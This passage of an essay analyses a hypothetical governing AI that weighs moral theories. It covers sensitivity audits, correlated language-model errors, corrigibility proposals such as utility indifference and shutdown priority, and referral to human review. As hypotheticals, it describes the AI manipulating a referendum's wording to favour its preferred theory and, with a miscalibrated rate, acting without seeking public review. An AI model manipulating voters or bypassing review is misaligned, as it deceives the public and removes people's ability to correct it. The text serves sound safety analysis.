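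The governing AI could violate the condition through a referendum. Suppose its meta-utility function makes whichever theory the majority endorses the correct one, and the AI expects to score 100 on a common scale if the total-welfare theory wins and 60 if the consent theory wins. With neutral wording, each theory has an even chance of winning, so the expected score is 80. Slanted wording raises the total-welfare theory's chance to 80% and the expected score to 92, a gain of 12 points. The AI would gain nothing from slanting the question if the votes were only evidence about something the wording couldn't change, because the slant would make them less informative.

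Treating credences as shares of public support is therefore risky when an AI learns them, because the AI can change the correct answer by persuading people. Designers could use what people thought before the AI began to influence them, but then the AI couldn't learn from anyone who later changed their mind for good reasons. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows people's preferences to change from round to round, but proves fundamental limits on learning the best way to help if those preferences adapt to what happened in earlier rounds.

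### Goals that allow their own replacement

Armstrong also proposes an agent that is indifferent to having its values changed. When its utility function changes from *u* to *v*, the agent receives a constant amount of utility equal to the difference in expected utility. If it expected 50 from keeping *u* and expects 30 from pursuing *v*, it receives an extra 20, so it gains nothing by blocking the change or bringing it about.

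The drawback of this indifference is that the agent ignores the values it is about to have. An AI that will learn tomorrow to value a forest will still cut it down today for a tiny gain. It also has no particular reason to maintain the systems that let people update it.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) criticizes the off-switch result for depending on an AI that already tries to serve a person's utility function, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It offers a way to modify any goal so that an AI pursuing it accepts updates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the AI a small set of separate utilities and proves that they are enough for corrigibility in a version of the game that Garber and colleagues study. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that an AI must represent uncertainty to defer,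 but it also gives shutdown commands strict priority, so that no gain on other tasks can outweigh them.

With strict priority, the AI's obedience no longer depends on what it has learned about welfare or consent. The designers must still specify what counts as a shutdown command and who may give one, but that is a much smaller task than choosing the right prior over everything people might value.

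## Testing how much error the settings can bear

People who can still correct a governing AI have to notice when it needs correcting. A wrong exchange rate between moral theories doesn't cause a visible malfunction, so an auditor has to look for it. The standard method is sensitivity analysis, which tests how far the inputs to a calculation can move before the answer changes.

### One setting at a time

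The auditor first fixes the list of options, because a statistical rule could otherwise change the scale during the test. Next, the auditor varies one setting at a time and records each value at which the AI's choice changes. The auditor then varies the settings together and calculates how much each possible choice would lose according to each theory.

In the expansion example, let *p* be the credence in the total-welfare theory and *s* the number of total-welfare points worth one consent point. Under expected choiceworthiness, the three policies have these totals:

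- rapid expansion: 100*p*
- slow expansion: 70*p* + 7*s*(1 − *p*)
- no expansion: 10*s*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.4, the totals are 40 for rapid expansion, 28 + 4.2*s* for slow expansion and 6*s* for no expansion. Rapid expansion has the highest total if *s* is below about 2.86, slow expansion if *s* is between 2.86 and about 15.6, and no expansion if *s* is higher. If the designers set the rate at 10, the AI chooses slow expansion, which is still the right choice if the correct rate is lower by a factor of up to 3.5 or higher by a factor of up to 1.56.

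At a rate of 10, one person's agreement was worth two years of good life. Slow expansion therefore ranks first as long as an agreement is worth between about seven months and just over three years. That range is narrow for designers who started out unsure whether the figure was two months or twenty years.

If the auditor keeps the rate at 10 and varies the credence, slow expansion ranks first whenever *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7. The nearer limit is 0.1 away from the designers' 0.4, and rewording a survey could easily move its result that far.

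The scores should be tested in the same way. The result switches to no expansion if slow expansion's score drops from 7 to below about 5.3 on the consent theory, or from 70 to below 45 on the total-welfare theory. Using My Favourite Theory or the Borda count as the aggregation rule also switches the result to no expansion.

A single decision is weak evidence about a system that makes thousands, so the auditor should repeat the test on a sample of the AI's real decisions and report how many change when, say, the rate doubles. Invented cases are a poor substitute because, like the survey scenarios that Szabo and Modgil criticize, they leave out the circumstances in which the AI will act.

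### Two settings together

Errors that don't change the choice separately can change it together. Raising the credence in the consent theory from 0.6 to 0.65 alone leaves slow expansion ahead, and so does raising the rate from 10 to 13 alone. With both changes, slow expansion totals 83.65 and no expansion totals 84.5, so the AI doesn't expand.

This table shows the winning policy for a wider set of combinations.

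| Credence in total-welfare theory | Rate 2 | Rate 5 | Rate 10 | Rate 20 | Rate 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Slow | Slow | None | None | None |
| 0.4 | Rapid | Slow | Slow | None | None |
| 0.6 | Rapid | Rapid | Slow | Slow | None |
| 0.8 | Rapid | Rapid | Rapid | Slow | Slow |

Slow expansion runs diagonally across the table because a higher credence in the total-welfare theory can make up for a higher value on consent. To see why, write an option's scores on the two theories as *W* and *C*. Its total is *pW* + (1 − *p*)*sC*. Dividing every total by *p* doesn't change their order, and leaves

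*W* + *kC*, where *k* = *s* × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

The credence and the exchange rate affect the choice only through their combined effect on *k*, the odds on the consent theory multiplied by the rate. The AI chooses slow expansion when *k* is between about 4.3 and 23.3, and the designers' settings give 1.5 × 10 = 15. The margins of 3.5 and 1.56 therefore apply to the combined error in the odds and the rate. If the correct values of both are 25% higher than the designers' settings, the AI should not expand.

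### Two mistakes that hide each other

An AI with a credence of 0.4 in the total-welfare theory and a rate of 10 has a *k* of 15, and so does an AI with a credence of 0.6 and a rate of 22.5. Both will make the same choice from any list of options, including gambles, so no one can tell them apart by testing only their choices between options.

This can also apply to systems that don't openly maximize expected choiceworthiness. In *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, Hänni and Popper (2023) use a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to show that, in a single decision, any procedure that is rational by their standards acts as if it maximizes one weighted sum of the theories' scores. An auditor could estimate the weights from such a system's behaviour, but couldn't separate each weight into a credence and a scale.

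Economists face the same difficulty when inferring people's beliefs from their choices. In an example from *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022), a woman thinks her husband has a 10% chance of recovering, but money would matter to her 81 times as much if he recovered. An observer who assumes that money matters equally either way will infer from her choices that she thinks he has a 90% chance. According to *Belief identification by proxy* (2023), this mistake is harmless if the observer only wants to predict which insurance she will buy. But the mistake matters if the husband's employer will extend his contract only when his chance of recovery is above 80%.

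A governing AI's hidden mistakes would also matter if someone used one of the numbers on its own. Suppose the correct settings are 0.4 and 10, but the designers have installed 0.6 and 22.5. The AI passes every test because the two errors cancel out. A better survey then leads the designers to correct the credence to 0.4 but not the rate. This raises *k* to 33.75, and the AI stops expanding, so correcting one mistake has made its choice worse. The error in the credence would also matter if the AI used My Favourite Theory in emergencies, because it would expand rapidly with a credence of 0.6 in the total-welfare theory and not at all with 0.4.

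Ordinary learning wouldn't expose the problem. Evidence that is three times as likely if the consent theory is true as if it is false triples the odds on that theory in both AIs, so *k* rises from 15 to 45 in each, and they still agree.

The economist Drèze describes two ways to separate probabilities from the scales they multiply. In his example, a sailor plans to cross from Bermuda to the Azores when a storm may be coming. An observer can't tell from the sailor's bets how likely he thinks each outcome is. But the sailor can take on extra crew, which makes losing the mast less likely, or wait for tomorrow's forecast, where the weather office supplies the probability of each possible result. The observer can separate the sailor's probabilities from his scales by seeing how his preferences respond to these changes.

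Neither method helps much with moral theories. The AI can't make a moral theory more likely to be true in the way that hiring a crew changes the chance of losing a mast, and there are no published odds of finding a good argument for one. If credences stand for shares of public support, a survey can measure them directly. Otherwise, the auditor needs the designers to state the credence and the rate separately, with reasons for each. A model that learned its trade-offs in training may not have separate numbers for the two.

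### Published tests

MacAskill and colleagues show how strongly the choice of scale can affect a moral argument. In their example, Harry is deciding whether to eat chicken. On ordinary morality, as they simplify it, an animal's welfare counts for one ten-thousandth of a human's, while on a rival view the two count equally. The rival view could raise animals to the human level or lower humans to the animal level. With the scores in their tables, Harry should give up chicken if his credence in the rival view is above about 0.9% on the first scaling, but only above about 98.9% on the second. If he splits his credence in the rival view equally between the two scalings, the threshold is about 1.8%, because the higher stakes on the first scaling dominate the calculation.

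The *Moral Parliament Tool*, software from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, applies this kind of test to charitable giving. Users assign delegates to moral outlooks, edit 19 hypothetical projects and choose how the delegates reach a decision. One test changed the decision rule but kept the same delegates, whose outlooks roughly followed a 2019 survey of the effective altruism community, a movement concerned with doing the most good. About 67% of respondents identified with utilitarianism, 12% with other forms of consequentialism, 8% with virtue ethics, 3.5% with deontology and 9.5% with something else.

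| Rule | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Preventing global catastrophes |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | A mixture of causes |
| Separate budgets, or Nash bargaining | The widest mixture |

Another test gave every outlook equal representation and varied the estimated benefits of one project, a fund for raising awareness of threats to humanity's survival. The default estimate put the fund's benefits at over 1,000 times those of a tuberculosis project, for anyone who fully valued everything both would do, yet the fund did poorly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When the researchers made its benefits ten times larger, expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining favoured it, but approval voting didn't. Nash bargaining is unaffected when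 all of one theory's scores grow tenfold, but here only one project's scores grew.

These tests show that the answer can depend heavily on the settings. They are less useful for measuring safety margins, because a single tenfold jump doesn't locate the point where the choice changes. An auditor would want to know whether that point is 1.1 times the default or 9 times.

The estimate that jumped was also largely factual, so the jump doesn't show how much error a moral exchange rate can bear. In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues isolate the moral disagreement by giving every project the same expected benefits, which they admit is unrealistic. Their version has six moral outlooks, three healthcare problems and eight rules for combining the outlooks. It can report which outlook the result satisfies least, which is close to the record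 of losses an auditor needs. In another application, to animal welfare, Rethink Priorities found that shrimp won under both the Borda count and ranked-choice voting, but called some of its assumptions about sentience and welfare contentious.

### What the safeguard saves, and when it fails

The auditor can measure a policy's loss under each theory as a share of the gap between that theory's best and worst options, which requires no exchange rate between theories. They can then compare these losses with those of an AI that is certain of one theory.

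| AI | Policy | Loss if total-welfare theory is right | Loss if consent theory is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of total welfare | Rapid | 0% | 100% |
| Certain of consent | None | 100% | 0% |
| Uncertain, rate of 10 | Slow | 30% | 30% |
| Uncertain, rate of 2 | Rapid | 0% | 100% |
| Uncertain, rate of 20 | None | 100% | 0% |

Moral uncertainty limits the loss to 30% whichever theory is right, provided the rate is reasonable. If the rate is badly wrong, the AI does exactly what an AI certain of one theory would do, and the full loss is possible again. It may even be more dangerous than the certain AI, because people who read in its specification that it gives the consent theory a credence of 0.6 might watch it less closely.

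The average benefit is smaller than the benefit in the worst case. Suppose the credences are right and losing all of one theory's range is as bad as losing all of the other's. Slow expansion then has an expected loss of 30%, compared with 40% for an AI certain of the consent theory. Still, the rate doesn't have to be very reliable for the safeguard to be worth having. If a bad rate is equally likely to produce rapid expansion or none, the uncertain AI has a lower expected loss than the AI certain of consent as long as the chance of a bad rate is below 50%.

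All of this depends on a good compromise being available. If slow expansion achieved only 55% of the best result on each theory, the uncertain AI would choose no expansion even at a rate of 10, and would offer no more protection than an AI certain of the consent theory.

### Errors that every decision shares

A governing AI applies one exchange rate to everything, so errors in that rate don't average out over many decisions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an exchange rate is bad enough to make a decision wrong, and the AI makes 1,000 decisions. If each decision had its own rate with an independent error, about 100 would go wrong, and the number would almost certainly be between 70 and 130. If all 1,000 use the same rate, there is a 90% chance that none go wrong and a 10% chance that all of them do. The expected number is 100 in both cases, but in the second, making more decisions doesn't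 reduce the 10% chance that all of them go wrong.

Independent errors in the rate would also vary in direction. The AI might wrongly override a family's refusal in a housing case but give too much weight to their objection to a new road. With a shared error, the same people keep losing, and they have no correctly decided similar cases to compare with their own.

A well-known argument for maximizing expected value relies on results averaging out over many decisions. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, imagines an official choosing between two responses to a disease. One has a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody, while the other is certain to save 400. Over 100 independent outbreaks, always choosing the risky response has only about a 2.8% chance of saving no more people than always choosing the safe one. If one hidden fact determined whether the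 risky response worked in all 100, that chance would be 50%. Zhao says the argument holds so long as the risks are independent, and leaves moral uncertainty aside. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, sets out the argument with the same assumption and finds exceptions even when it is true, including decisions with very high stakes. The assumption fails completely for uncertainty about which moral theory is right, because the answer is the same in every decision the AI makes.

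Designers might instead try to prevent the error by averaging many opinions when they set the rate. If *n* advisers have errors of typical size *σ*, and any two advisers' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the average has an error of typical size

*σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

With 100 independent advisers, the error shrinks to a tenth of its original size. If the advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, it shrinks only to about 71%, and consulting more advisers barely reduces it further.

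If the advisers are language models, their errors can be highly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates and found that averaging across 15 models left their shared error almost unchanged, whereas independent errors would have shrunk by a factor of 3.87.

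Voting has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

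The researchers could detect the shared errors because all of these questions had known answers. The value of one person's agreement has no known answer. If 15 models all put that value at about two months of good life, they could be right, or they could match because they learned from similar text.

### What to do when the answer is fragile

Designers who can't defend a single credence can give a range. MacAskill and colleagues use exact numbers but believe all their claims would still hold with imprecise credences. At a rate of 10, a range from 0.35 to 0.5 for the total-welfare theory is enough to choose slow expansion, which wins throughout. A range from 0.25 to 0.5 isn't enough, because not expanding wins at the lower end. The wider range still rules out rapid expansion, which never wins, but the AI needs another rule to choose between the remaining two options. The designers have to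 specify that rule and the ends of the range, and a small change to either end can determine whether one option wins throughout.

The designers also need to say which credences go with which rates. In *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995) use a set of pairs, each a probability and a scale of values, to represent preferences that leave some options unranked. For the governing AI, three such pairs might be a credence of 0.3 with a rate of 6.4, 0.4 with 10, and 0.5 with 15. All three have a *k* of about 15 and lead the AI to choose slow expansion. If the designers write down only the separate ranges, 0.3 to 0.5 and 6.4 to 15, they also allow the pair of 0.3 and 15, which leads the AI to choose no expansion and which they may never have found plausible.

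Another response is to choose a policy that is acceptable across many settings, even if it is best under few of them. The AI could accept only policies that lose at most 35% of any theory's range, a rule that needs neither credences nor an exchange rate. Slow expansion is the only policy that meets this limit, and no policy meets a limit of 25%. The designers also have to decide which theories count, because even a theory with a credence of one in a million could rule out a policy. Each theory's range also depends on which options are listed. If the AI gains the machines that could settle thousands of worlds, slow expansion loses 93% of the total-welfare theory's range.

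Counting the settings under which each policy wins still involves these choices, because whoever draws up the table in effect decides how probable each rate is by choosing which rates to include. Slow expansion wins in 8 of the 20 combinations in the earlier table, and the other two policies win in 6 each. Adding a column for a rate of 80 would tie slow expansion and no expansion at 9 wins each.

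The AI could also refer a decision to people when plausible settings lead to different choices. This takes time and money, and MacAskill and colleagues show how to calculate how much it is worth paying to settle a moral question first. In their example, a foundation is about to spend $10 million on malaria nets, which would provide 100,000 years of healthy life. It has a 1% credence in a view on which a campaign for cage-free hens would do as much good as 3.8 million such years. Learning for certain which view is right would be worth 37,000 years of healthy life on average, or $3.7 million. A real inquiry would give a less certain answer, so it would be worth less.

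A governing AI shouldn't use this calculation alone to decide when to ask for public review. The result depends on the exchange rate in dispute, so an AI that badly undervalues consent is less likely to let people correct it. Suppose a review would establish which theory is right, but the delay would lose 35 points on the total-welfare theory and none on the consent theory. At a rate of 10, the review's expected value is 86, against 70 for expanding slowly at once, so the AI asks. At a rate of 2, the review's expected value is 38, against 40 for rapid expansion, so the AI expands rapidly without asking.

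Referral is probably the best of these responses for a governing AI, provided that people choose the settings to compare and the AI can't narrow them. If they try only rates from 8 to 12, the AI will report that slow expansion is best at every rate tested, even if the correct rate is 20. If they try every rate anyone has proposed, the AI may refer more decisions than people can consider properly. The designers must also say who decides, whether the AI may learn new settings from the answer, and what it does in the meantime. If it delays expansion until people decide, the society follows the policy that the consent theory ranks highest during the delay.
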